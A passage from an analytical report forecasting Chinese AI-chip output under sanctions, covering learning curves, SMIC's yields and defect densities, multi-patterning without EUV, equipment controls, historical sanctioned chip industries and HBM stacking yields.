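For a foundry with these volumes, 72% is an upper bound on the damage from sanctions, because a country that loses access to foreign suppliers and customers keeps what it has already learned from them. Suppose the foundry has experience of 9 at the cutoff, and over the next few years its own output rises from 1 to 5 while output abroad grows from 50 to 100. With continued access, its experience would reach 20 and its costs would fall by 25%. If it is cut off, it keeps the experience it has already gained from abroad, so its experience reaches 13 and its costs fall by 12%. Its costs end up about 17% higher than with continued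 access, which is a real handicap but far below 72%.

These results depend on the scale of production because the formula adds a constant of 1. If both volumes in the original example were a hundred times larger, the constant would hardly matter, and a foundry that had learned nothing from abroad would have costs 111% higher. Experience with other technologies would reduce the cost penalty. If the foundry in the original example had also made 20 units of other chips, its penalty would drop from 72% to 34%. That may understate the penalty for SMIC, since the formula weights all other technologies equally, and Cabral and Leiblein found no benefit from older ones.

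How much foreign learning a sanctioned country loses depends on how the knowledge travels. Goldberg and colleagues can't tell this from their data, but they suggest several routes. Chip designers take what they learn at one foundry to another, and equipment makers such as ASML do the same between customers. Companies also license technology, do joint research and hire each other's engineers. Sanctions have closed some of these routes to China and narrowed others. But Huawei was a TSMC customer until 2020, so it could have brought useful knowledge to SMIC.

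How much foreign experience China would miss also depends on the chip generation. Foreign companies have already made enormous numbers of 7 nm chips and are moving on to newer processes, so China would miss relatively little new foreign experience at 7 nm. It would miss much more at 5 nm and below, where it would be starting a new generation without the access to foreign experience that previous latecomers had. In their review of the industry's history, Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

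### Problems with the foundry estimates

Goldberg and colleagues' main result holds up when they change their assumptions about competition. The learning rate is 22.9% if foundries compete on price and 22.1% if each foundry ignores its rivals' reactions. Both versions infer cost from price, so comparing them doesn't test whether that step is sound. A government that subsidised a foundry's early production would also make its starting prices low, and the estimate of foreign learning would then include some of the subsidy's effect. Goldberg and colleagues say they can't rule this out for China, but they think it's an unlikely explanation overall because all the latecomers in their data entered at low prices.

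The survey also records only the country of the foundry that filled each order, so the model treats each country as a single company. For China that company is supposed to be SMIC, but TSMC has factories in Shanghai and Nanjing. If a TSMC factory in China benefits from TSMC's experience in Taiwan, the model counts the improvement as knowledge passing between companies. The cross-border effect could therefore partly reflect transfers within a company, which wouldn't help SMIC.

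The survey's most important limitation for forecasting output is that it records wafer prices, which reflect only part of any improvement in yield. A foundry can make wafers more cheaply by running its machines faster or scrapping fewer wafers, without changing the share of dies that work. Customers and foundries also usually split the risk of poor yields in their contracts. For example, one TSMC contract guaranteed a yield of at least 65% on the first 300 wafers. DRAM prices reflect much more of the improvement because they are for finished chips. Irwin and Klenow cite an OECD estimate that yield losses accounted for about 80% of the cost of making a 64-kilobit chip in 1982.

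The 22.3% figure therefore can't go straight into a yield forecast. I think the study's more useful implication is that a latecomer's costs depend heavily on other people's experience, and that its own production history is a poor guide to how fast it would have improved alone.

### Learning as engineering work

Both of these studies treat learning as an automatic result of making more chips. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), Hatch and Mowery use the defect densities of new processes to argue that learning comes from deliberate effort to raise yields.

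The earlier paper *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) describes the work in more detail. Some defects come from stray particles. Others arise when a manufacturing step drifts outside its physical tolerances, which is a particular problem in new processes because engineers don't yet understand the settings well. Factories reduced defects faster when they assigned more engineers to finding and fixing this second kind of problem, whatever their production volume.

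This helps a sanctioned country in one respect, since it can hire more engineers even if it can't buy more machines. But experienced engineers are scarce too. Hatch and Mowery found that introducing a new process slows improvement in a factory's existing ones by drawing away the people working on them. If SMIC has to improve N+3 and develop N+4 with the same engineers, a forecaster shouldn't assume that both will go as fast as either would alone.

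A company usually develops a process in one facility and then moves it to a larger factory, and Hatch and Mowery found that some knowledge is lost in the move. Companies lost less when they had a dedicated development facility, put it close to the factory and installed the same equipment in both. Matching the equipment could be difficult for a Chinese chipmaker that has to fill a new factory with whatever it can get, such as imported machines of different ages and domestic substitutes. The company might then have to relearn at its second factory part of what it learned at its first, and a national forecast that uses one yield curve for all of SMIC's wafers would not account for this.

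Appleyard and colleagues also found that factories that started badly had trouble catching up, especially with the most advanced processes. They compared costs using the yields of eight processes for making 4-megabit DRAM, assuming that every wafer cost $1,000. At that price, a die would cost about $15 if every die worked. One early producer with poor yields would have paid almost $14 more per working die than the best producer. The gaps narrowed over time, but some remained after three years.

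Factories that start with poor yields tend to stay behind, so SMIC's greater room for improvement isn't enough reason to forecast that its yields will converge on TSMC's. Poor initial yields can also result from a company's choice of when to start production. Some companies in the Berkeley sample waited until they understood a process well before moving it into production, while others moved early and fixed the problems in the factory. Appleyard and colleagues calculated that arriving late usually cost DRAM makers more than poor yields did, because prices fell so quickly. Huawei has a different reason to move early, since it can't buy the chips elsewhere. Initial yields at SMIC may therefore look worse than those of a foundry that could wait, even if SMIC's engineers are equally good.

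### Why experiments take so long

Chip engineers learn mostly by experiment. They change one step for some of the wafers in a batch and compare the results with the rest. *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (Bohn and Lapré, 2011) explains why this is slow. Each wafer is built up in dozens of layers, and the full effect of a change may not be visible until the last one. Even batches given priority generally take more than a month. A single factory might have 50 experiments in progress at once.

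The results are also noisy, because wafers differ for many reasons unrelated to the change. One of Bohn and Lapré's examples compares 14 treated wafers with 10 untreated ones. If the yield of individual wafers has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about four points, so the engineers would probably miss a change that raised yield by two points. To have a good chance of detecting it, they would need roughly 400 wafers of each kind. A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month and sets aside 5% of them for experiments would need about seven weeks to supply all 800.

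If engineers know which layer causes a fault, they can often measure a small test structure on that layer and get an answer in days. They can also look for patterns in ordinary production data, which costs very little but can't tell them what a completely new method would do. Scale still helps, because a factory with more wafers can run more and larger experiments. Multi-patterning probably slows learning, since the extra exposures make each wafer take longer and add sources of variation. A factory without EUV would then have more problems to solve and learn less from each experiment.

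Experiments also use up capacity. Bohn and Lapré report that chipmakers typically use every wafer for experiments when they start debugging a process, then cut the share to about 5%. Wafer starts early in a ramp can therefore greatly overstate how many wafers could become products.

Learning rates vary widely, even within one company. Bohn and Lapré had data from a chip company on how much it had to produce to raise yield by ten percentage points. The amount varied more than twentyfold, from under 10 units to over 200, with the units disguised to protect the company. Bohn and Lapré attribute the variation partly to better systems for running experiments, knowledge gained from other products, and the resources the company gave to experiments at the time. Outsiders can see almost none of these factors at SMIC.

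### How much ramps vary

The Berkeley programme gives the best evidence of how much factories differ. Robert Leachman and David Hodges, who worked on it, reported in 1996 on 28 factories in the United States, Asia and Europe. The factories had similar equipment and made similar products, but their defect densities and several other performance measures differed by factors of three to five.

A fourfold range around the earlier estimate of 0.26 defects per cm² for N+3 runs from 0.13 to 0.52. Under the Poisson formula, the yield of a 400 mm² accelerator die would then be between 12% and 59%. That range is about as wide as the range of starting yields in the previous section's three-year table. The Berkeley data are 30 years old, and far fewer companies are now at the leading edge, so the spread among those that remain may be smaller today.

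TSMC's recent record is much better than the Berkeley average. In 2020 it told customers that its 5 nm process had fewer defects than 7 nm had at the same stage, with roughly 0.1 per cm² as volume production began. Feng and Ma give 0.13 for early 7 nm. At 0.1 defects per cm², a 400 mm² die would yield 67%. These figures are the easiest for forecasters to find, but they're a poor model for SMIC because TSMC had more customers and experience than any other foundry and used EUV at 5 nm. Companies are also more likely to publish their defect density when it is low.

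Intel's 10 nm process is a more useful comparison. Intel had more experience of advanced logic than almost anyone, and it could buy any machine on the market. It planned to have 10 nm products around 2016 but only reached volume production in 2019. In April 2018 it told investors that yields were improving more slowly than expected and blamed the number of patterning steps the process needed without EUV. SMIC faces the same kind of difficulty with its finest wires.

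GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, also planned a 7 nm process that would use DUV at first. It dropped the process in August 2018, before volume production, mainly for financial reasons. Of the three companies outside China that tried to make chips of this class with DUV alone, TSMC succeeded, Intel was about three years late and GlobalFoundries stopped. (Samsung used EUV for its 7 nm process from the start.) Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest it isn't close to zero.

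### The ramps missing from the data

None of the statistical studies would have captured GlobalFoundries' attempt. Irwin and Klenow's data include a company only once it ships a chip, and Goldberg and colleagues' data include a foundry only once a surveyed customer buys a wafer from it. The Berkeley researchers could study only companies that let them into their factories. A process that never reached production doesn't appear in any of these datasets, and one that arrived three years late looks like a normal ramp that started later.

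Irwin and Klenow repeated their analysis using only companies that produced continuously, to check whether companies leaving the market had distorted the results. The learning rates were nearly identical. This supports their estimates of how fast successful companies learned, but it doesn't show how many others tried to start and failed.

Even the successful ramps can look smoother than they were. One of the eight DRAM processes that Appleyard and colleagues studied began with such low yields that each working die cost up to $1,466 more than the best producer's. At $15 for a die before yield losses, only about 1% of its dies worked at the worst point. Appleyard and colleagues left those early months off the scale of their graph so that readers could see the differences between the other seven processes. Anyone who estimated the range of starting yields from that graph would miss the worst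 case in the sample.

The buyers' survey has a similar problem. From 2005 to 2008, customers also reported the yields they were getting, and every order from China fell in the top group, between 76% and 100%, compared with 89% of orders from Taiwan. Goldberg and colleagues attribute this to China mostly making older chips whose problems had long been solved, while Taiwan was making the newest ones. Someone who took these figures at face value would conclude that Chinese foundries were better at making chips than TSMC.

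A forecast based on past ramps therefore needs a separate allowance for the chance that a new process stalls. In China, a stall would probably look different from the ones above. Intel could keep selling chips from its older process while it fixed the new one, and GlobalFoundries' customers could go to TSMC. Huawei can't go to TSMC, and the Chinese government may be willing to pay for production that would make no commercial sense elsewhere. A process that a Western company would have delayed or cancelled might therefore go into production in China at a yield of 10% or 20%. The number of wafers would then seem normal, and only the number of working chips would reveal the failure.

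## Chipmaking under equipment restrictions

A DUV machine can't print the finest lines of a 7 nm chip directly, so SMIC forms them in several steps. The extra steps create more chances for defects, require tighter alignment, take up machine time and delay the results of engineers' experiments. A forecaster who applies another company's learning curve to SMIC has to adjust it for these effects, and for the chance that machines, spare parts or outside engineers become harder to get.

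### Printing fine lines without EUV

Engineers measure how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The best DUV machines, which shine their light through a film of water, can print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC's N+3 process has wires 32.5 nm apart and that its fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, sit on a grid with a pitch of about 32 nm. EUV machines use light with one fourteenth the wavelength of DUV light and can print patterns about as fine as N+3's in a single exposure.

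According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology blog, the workaround is to print a coarse pattern, deposit a thin layer of material along the edges of each line, and use that layer as a finer mask for etching. Each printed line has two edges, so it produces two thin strips at half the original pitch. This is called self-aligned double patterning, and repeating it on the strips gives quadruple patterning. For N+3's fins, Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart, which become 64 nm apart after the first round and 32 nm after the second.

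The result is a set of identical parallel lines, but a working circuit needs lines that stop and start. The factory therefore has to use more masks to cut the lines, and each cut has to land in exactly the right place.

### How the extra steps slow a ramp

Every added film, etch and cut can ruin a die. If 99.9% of dies survive each step, a hundred extra steps multiply the yield by 0.90. On a 400 mm² die, that is equivalent to adding 0.025 defects per cm², about a tenth of the density assumed for N+3 in the yield examples. If the added steps are harder than average and only 99.5% of dies survive each one, the multiplier drops to 0.61.

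Alignment errors cause a different kind of loss. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains that edge placement errors, in which a feature's edge misses its intended position, get worse as multi-patterning becomes more aggressive. The finest wires on N+3 alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, which Ahmad and Wagner read as a sign of quadruple patterning. Errors like these often affect the same part of every die or wafer, and a smaller die doesn't avoid such systematic losses the way it avoids stray particles.

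The extra exposures also reduce the number of wafers each machine can process. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) estimated the capacity of SMIC's first 7 nm factory, which they had heard would have 15 advanced DUV machines. They assumed 60 layers per wafer and 165 layers an hour per machine, half the speed that ASML advertises for its newest model. That gives about 30,000 wafers a month if the machines never stop, or about 24,000 if they run 80% of the time. If a later process needed 70 exposures, the same machines running 80% of the time could process only about 20,000.

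Patel and colleagues also estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography is about 30% of the total cost of a wafer, so each wafer would cost about 17% to 18% more, not counting any loss of yield.

The longest delay is the last one, between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with around three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. 3DTested, a hardware site, splits the eight months into six for the wafer and two for packaging and assembly. The site describes the TSMC figure as a wafer cycle time, so the fairer comparison is probably six months against three. The eight-month estimate is for the 910C, which SMIC makes on the older N+2 process,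 and N+3 may take longer.

A factory with a six-month cycle gets the final results of a process change twice a year, while one with a three-month cycle gets them four times. Suppose defect density falls toward its floor by the same proportion in each cycle, and the faster factory's decay rate is 0.045 a month, the average in the earlier three-year table. The slower factory's rate is then 0.0225 a month. If both start at 0.26 defects per cm² with a floor of 0.10, yield on a 400 mm² die after three years would be 50% at the slower factory and 59% at the faster one.

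This probably overstates the handicap. Factories run many experiments at once, and engineers can often test a single layer in days, as Bohn and Lapré described. Some of SMIC's cycle time may also be time that wafers spend waiting for scarce machines, which would shorten as SMIC installs more. But long cycles also expose more wafers to undetected faults. At 10,000 wafer starts a month and a six-month cycle, 60,000 wafers are in progress at any time, so a fault that only appears in the final test could already have damaged tens of thousands of them.

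Cycle time also affects which year's wafers a forecaster should count. If production takes the full eight months, a wafer that enters the factory after April can't become a finished accelerator in the same calendar year.

### SMIC's processes from N+1 to N+4

SMIC publishes almost nothing about its advanced processes, so most of the public evidence comes from laboratories that buy Huawei phones and take the chips apart. They measure the smallest cells in the circuit and calculate how many transistors fit into a square millimetre.

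By 2022, SMIC was shipping chips made on N+1, its first 7 nm process. In 2023 it made the Kirin 9000S phone processor on N+2, which Patel and colleagues considered comparable in density to TSMC's 2018 process. In December 2025, TechInsights identified N+3 in the Kirin 9030 and judged the process much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*).

The table compares each process with TSMC's nearest equivalent. The N+2 density is inferred from the cell dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner give, and the N+4 density is their projection.

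| SMIC process | First major chip | Million transistors per mm² | Nearest TSMC process | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | Kirin 9000S, 2023 | about 93 | N7, 2018 | 5 years |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030, 2025 | 113 | N6, 2020 | 5 years |
| N+4 | Ascend 970, expected late 2028 | about 138 | N5, 2020 | up to 8 years |

The last gap could be shorter if SMIC uses N+4 for a phone chip before the Ascend 970. But according to Ahmad and Wagner, the step should be difficult because SMIC would probably have to shrink two more wiring layers to around 35 nm, which would move them from double to quadruple patterning. SMIC could relax one of these layers but would lose flexibility in connecting the transistors.

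Researchers disagree about how much N+3 differs from N+2. TechInsights found little improvement in the spacing of fins and gates, according to Fudzilla, and traced most of the gain to finer wiring. Ahmad and Wagner measured gates 9.5% closer together than on N+2. The disagreement affects forecasts because SMIC should be able to reuse most of what it learned on N+2 if the transistors barely changed, with new problems concentrated in the wiring, but less of it if the transistors changed too.

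Forecasters should also check how a density figure was calculated. Huawei's roadmap gives 155 million transistors per mm² for the Kirin 9030, according to Lin, Ma and Cui (2026) in *Huawei's Tau (τ) Law, another DeepSeek moment*, a note from the broker Bernstein. The teardown figure for the same chip is 113 million. Huawei's later targets also count transistors in stacked logic dies, so the figures can rise without any improvement in SMIC's printing.

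SMIC appears to have gained most of its manufacturing experience from phone chips and only a small share from AI accelerators. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* reports that shipments since 2023 passed that total in October 2026. If every chip were the size of the Kirin 9030 and 70% of dies worked, making them would have taken about 320,000 wafers. Making the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would take about 43,000 wafers, at 50 good dies per wafer. The phone figure is rough, since some of these products may contain smaller or older chips.

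Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to share that experience by licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong is expected to process several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Two companies can now work on the same faults, which partly makes up for the learning from abroad that China has lost. Hua Hong still has to adapt the process to its own factory, so its first wafers will probably yield less than SMIC's.

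### Grading the yield reports

A teardown of a working chip bought in a shop shows that SMIC can make the design, but not its yield, the share of chips that work. Every public yield figure therefore comes from insiders, analysts or rumour.

The table converts the yields in the main reports into defect densities with the Poisson formula, assuming a die of 665 mm² for Ascend chips and 140 mm² for phone chips. The highest grade given to any figure is "fair", which means it came from a major newspaper citing people with direct knowledge. A "weak" figure reached the public second-hand or rests on hearsay, and a "very weak" figure is an anonymous claim with no supporting evidence.

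| Reported figure | What it describes | Implied defects per cm² | Origin | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 defects per cm² | N+2 in 2023 | 0.14 | Contacts in China | Weak |
| 20%, rising to nearly 40% | Ascend chips, early 2024 to early 2025 | 0.24, falling to 0.14 | Insiders quoted by the *Financial Times* | Fair |
| 30% | Ascend dies, forecast for end of 2025 | 0.18 | Morgan Stanley, through social media | Weak |
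| 70% | Ascend 910B, forecast for 2027 | 0.05 | Morgan Stanley, through a forum post | Weak |
| 60% to 70% | SMIC's "5 nm" process | 0.25 to 0.36 | Anonymous Weibo account | Very weak |

The 2023 figure is hearsay, as Patel and colleagues warned when they published it. As physical evidence, they noted that the structures in photographs of the chip looked clean and that phones with the chip performed consistently. Neither observation can distinguish a yield of 50% from one of 80%.

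According to TrendForce, the *Financial Times* reported that yields had doubled to nearly 40%, making Huawei's Ascend production profitable for the first time. TechPowerUp notes that the report relies on unnamed insiders. If the figures are right and apply to SMIC, defect density fell by about 4.7% a month, almost exactly the average Leachman found in 1990s factories, all of which could buy whatever equipment they wanted.

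But TSMC made many of the dies in Ascend chips during that period. If the yield figure covers the whole Ascend line, some of the apparent learning at SMIC may come from TSMC's dies. The figure could also count as good the dies that Huawei sold with faulty cores switched off, which would make SMIC's defect density look lower than it was.

The reports also contradict one another. They put SMIC's defect density at 0.14 in 2023, 0.24 in early 2024, 0.14 a year later and 0.18 at the end of 2025. SMIC could have had two setbacks, but the reports more likely used different sources and definitions.

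Morgan Stanley's 30% figure comes from Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which was based only on a snippet posted online. The 70% yield forecast comes from a post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a discussion on a defence forum. It describes the bank's cut to its 2025 revenue forecast as nearly half, but the figures in the post amount to a cut of 60%. The 70% yield is also hard to believe, because on a 665 mm² die it would require about 0.05 defects per cm², less than the roughly 0.07 that Patel and colleagues gave for TSMC's mature processes. It is more plausible if Morgan Stanley counted partly defective dies.

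Wccftech repeated the Weibo claim about 5 nm and noted that others disputed it. The claim omits the die size, so it is of little use even if true.

No source in the table reports a yield for accelerator dies on N+3, the process that matters most for 2026 and 2027. Another post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* says that N+3 yields must reach at least 50% for the Ascend 950 to succeed, which would mean 0.17 defects per cm² on a 400 mm² die. People sometimes repeat this target as if SMIC had already achieved it. The earlier figure of 0.26 defects per cm² is an assumption, and it is higher than the best estimates for N+2, as one would expect from a newer process with finer wiring.

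### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

TechInsights confirmed that SMIC could make phone chips on N+3 but doubted from the start that the process would suit accelerators. One of its analysts, quoted by 3DTested, expected significant yield problems because of the tightly spaced wires. In March 2026, TechInsights judged that N+3 was not viable for data-centre chips, but added that China might continue with the process anyway out of national pride.

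Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) discussed a way around the problem. Chinese designers could get reasonable yields and large volumes by using advanced packaging to join smaller dies. Huawei had already done this when it moved from the 910C's 665 mm² dies to the 950's 400 mm² ones.

The earlier example assumed the same defect density for both designs and gave 3.6 times as many good dies per wafer for the new one. But Huawei also changed process. On N+2, at 0.14 defects per cm², a wafer yields about 32 good dies of 665 mm². On N+3, at 0.26, it yields about 50 good dies of 400 mm², only 1.6 times as many. Under these assumptions, the area of working silicon per wafer hardly changes, from about 21,000 mm² to 20,000 mm², because the smaller dies roughly offset the new process's higher defect density.

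N+3 also packs about 22% more transistors into the same area than N+2. Each of the 950's dies is 40% smaller than an N+2 die of the 910C's size, but because of the higher density it has room for only about 27% fewer transistors.

Huawei may not be able to keep its dies small. Its roadmap projects a fourfold rise in performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the 970, but Epoch AI expects N+4 to increase density by only about 20%. Most of the remaining gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If all of it came from extra silicon, each 970 would need the equivalent of six or seven of today's 400 mm² dies. A wafer that supplies 25 Ascend 950s would then supply about seven 970s at the same yield. Forecast unit output could therefore fall sharply in 2029 even if SMIC's engineers do everything right.

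According to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Huawei now expects its Ascend 960DT to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on N+3. The earlier launch may mean that yields are better than Huawei feared, but it could also be a response to demand, and a launch date doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make.

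### Machines, inspection and repairs

The controls have never cut SMIC off from DUV lithography completely. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 machines to some SMIC facilities, and that these machines are good enough for 7 nm chips. The United States often announces controls months before the Netherlands and Japan match them, and Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

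Chinese companies also buy equipment for one another. According to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, SMIC obtained American machines through SiEn and Pensun, two Chinese firms that had told the suppliers they would use the machines only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. SMIC was reportedly aiming for 7 nm capacity of 50,000 wafers a month. Deals like this make it hard to infer a company's capacity from customs records or its own purchases.

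Inspection tools affect learning more directly than lithography machines do. They find the particles, broken lines and misplaced edges that engineers need to trace. The American company KLA dominates the market for these tools. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to two dozen more types of chipmaking equipment, including some inspection and measurement tools. A factory with too few inspection tools can still process wafers, but it doesn't find many of its faults until the final electrical test. SMIC's long cycle time then slows its learning even more, since early inspection is the main way to learn before a wafer is finished.

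Servicing affects both volume and yield. In 2023 ASML could still service the machines it was allowed to sell to SMIC, but American engineers had largely stopped supporting China's advanced factories after the October 2022 rules. If a shortage of spare parts cut machine uptime from 90% to 70%, wafer starts would fall by 22%. Yields would probably fall too, because worn or poorly calibrated machines print less accurately and multi-patterning tolerates very little error. The servicing ban in the proposed MATCH Act would therefore threaten both wafer starts and yields.

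### Chinese-made lithography machines

China has begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines. Li (2026) described the programme in July as moving towards limited commercial use, in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. The leading machine comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, and SMIC and Huawei are testing it.

*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, which found that Huawei was coordinating China's effort to build lithography machines, investing in suppliers and persuading factories to try their machines. Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If that is true, production depends on lenses that China can't openly buy, and building more machines would require either more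 of those lenses or a Chinese replacement.

A new machine also has to work within an existing process. It may print slightly differently from the ASML machines already in use, and critical layers need to line up to within a few nanometres. SMIC could start by using the Chinese machines for the coarser layers, which would free its ASML machines for the difficult ones. This would raise output before the new machines could print the finest wires, so they may increase volume sooner than they improve yield.

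EUV is much further away. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source with a claimed 90% of its components made in China. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that its output is 15 watts and that the company is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, and the light source is only one part of the machine.

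*Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026) reports that Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed the same month that China is working on EUV. But experts interviewed for Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said he had not yet heard of a factory using the DUV machine China announced several years ago for mass production. Epoch AI also expects no usable Chinese EUV machine before 2030. A forecast to 2029 can reasonably leave out Chinese EUV, but it should include Chinese DUV machines as a source of uncertainty about wafer starts.

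### Other chipmakers cut off from equipment

The Soviet Union spent decades building a chip industry while CoCom, a committee of Western governments, restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc. Soviet factories responded by copying Western chips and using smuggled machines. In 1985 the CIA found that they were regularly reproducing Intel and Motorola processors about five years after the originals. American officials estimated that year that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk to between four and six years, down from 10 to 15 in the mid-1970s.

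Those estimates describe which chips Soviet factories could make, but a copied processor, like a Kirin bought in a shop, shows little about yield. Historians have since described factories that struggled with impure chemicals and silicon, and with smuggled machines that no manufacturer would service. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union had well under a million personal computers, while the United States had tens of millions. Similarly, East Germany presented a 1-megabit memory chip to its leader, Erich Honecker, in 1988 but never mass-produced it.

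China is better placed than the Soviet Union was in production volume, which matters most here, because SMIC has sold tens of millions of chips. The Soviet case still shows that judging an industry by its most advanced product can be misleading. A country can stay a steady five years behind in technology while being much further behind in volume, which is harder to see.

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was cut off from American suppliers before its factory was running. It had planned to start mass-producing DRAM in 2019, at up to 60,000 wafers a month, using technology developed with Taiwan's UMC. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers, UMC suspended its work, and Jinhua missed its target. In 2024 an American judge acquitted the company of stealing trade secrets from Micron, but by then it had lost more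 than five years. Epoch AI nevertheless lists Jinhua among the companies likely to make HBM in meaningful volumes by 2030.

SMIC had a working process and a stock of installed machines when the restrictions on it tightened, so Jinhua's experience isn't a good guide to SMIC's existing lines. It is more relevant to the new factories in China's expansion plans, which still need foreign machines installed and adjusted.

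Russia set ambitious targets and has mostly missed them. In 2022 the government planned to spend about 3.2 trillion roubles on the chip industry and to make 28 nm chips domestically by 2030. Two years later officials announced Russia's first domestic lithography machine, designed for 350 nm, a generation that leading chipmakers had reached in the mid-1990s. Packaging has been a problem too. The newspaper *Vedomosti* reported in 2024 that more than half of the Baikal processors packaged in Russia were defective. Packaging is usually one of the easier stages of chipmaking, but Russian companies had relied on foreign suppliers for it and had little experience.

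Russia is a poor model for China's output because it has a much smaller market, fewer engineers and no large contract chipmaker. But its record shows that money and official deadlines can't replace working equipment and manufacturing experience.

### Does restriction delay the curve, flatten it or cap it?

Equipment restrictions could change the decay formula's inputs by raising the starting defect density, delaying the start, slowing improvement, or raising the defect density floor. They could also limit the number of wafers, which the formula doesn't include.

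The evidence for a delay is the strongest because it comes from physical chips. SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes each appeared about five years after TSMC's equivalent. Sanctions don't explain the whole delay, since SMIC was already behind TSMC in 2019. The gap looks likely to widen with N+4, which suggests that each step without EUV is harder than the last.

The long cycle time and the limits on inspection tools should slow SMIC's learning, but the best-sourced yield figures imply an average pace. Those figures are too uncertain to show whether SMIC is learning more slowly than average. A forecaster could reasonably use decay rates between about half the historical average and the average itself, and treat anything faster as unlikely.

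A higher floor is plausible but unproven. SMIC's floor can't be identified until its yields have stopped improving for at least a year, and SMIC may keep introducing new processes before that happens.

The firmest limit is on volume, and it is set by the number of working machines and the exposures each wafer needs. Moving to a denser process raises this limit only slightly. If N+4 fits 20% more transistors into the same area but needs 70 exposures per wafer instead of 60, each lithography machine produces only about 3% more transistors a month, even if yield stays the same. The lower yields of a new process would more than cancel that gain for at least the first year.

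## Memory and packaging as the limit on output

Lithography machines limit how many logic dies SMIC can make, but in 2025 Huawei had more logic dies than it had memory for. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 Ascends because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In that year's trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not its controls on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

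### Why the yield of a stack compounds

An HBM stack starts as DRAM wafers. The factory etches fine vertical holes, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), through each die and fills them with metal to carry signals between layers. It then grinds the wafer thin, cuts it into dies and bonds eight or twelve of them on top of a base die, which routes data in and out. A crack or a bad joint in any layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer survives with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ.

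| Chance that each layer survives | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |

The formula treats failures in different layers as independent, but whether they are depends on how the factory bonds the layers. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, explains that Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time, while SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, heats the whole stack at once. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method. Heating the whole stack at once can spoil several of its layers together. When failures cluster this way, the yield is higher than pⁿ for the same average failure rate per layer, just as clustered defects raise the yield of logic dies.

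HBM output also depends on how many dies work and how many stacks survive assembly. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70% of its eight-layer stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. At that yield, CXMT would have to start about 33 dies for every good stack, while SK Hynix, with an overall yield of around 70%, would need about 11. CXMT would need to test its dies before stacking them, because at a 35% die yield only about one untested stack in 4,400 would contain eight good dies.

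A 70% stacking yield over eight layers implies that each layer survives about 95.6% of the time. At the same rate, 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive, and each good stack would take about 59 dies. A twelve-layer stack holds 50% more data than an eight-layer stack but would use 1.8 times as much silicon.

### The foreign stockpile

In 2025, Huawei relied on memory it had bought abroad. The United States announced its HBM controls in December 2024 but did not require full compliance until about four weeks later. In those weeks, according to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, out of 11.4 million it supplied in total. Samsung had spare stacks because it had failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers. Other suppliers brought the Chinese total to about 13 million.

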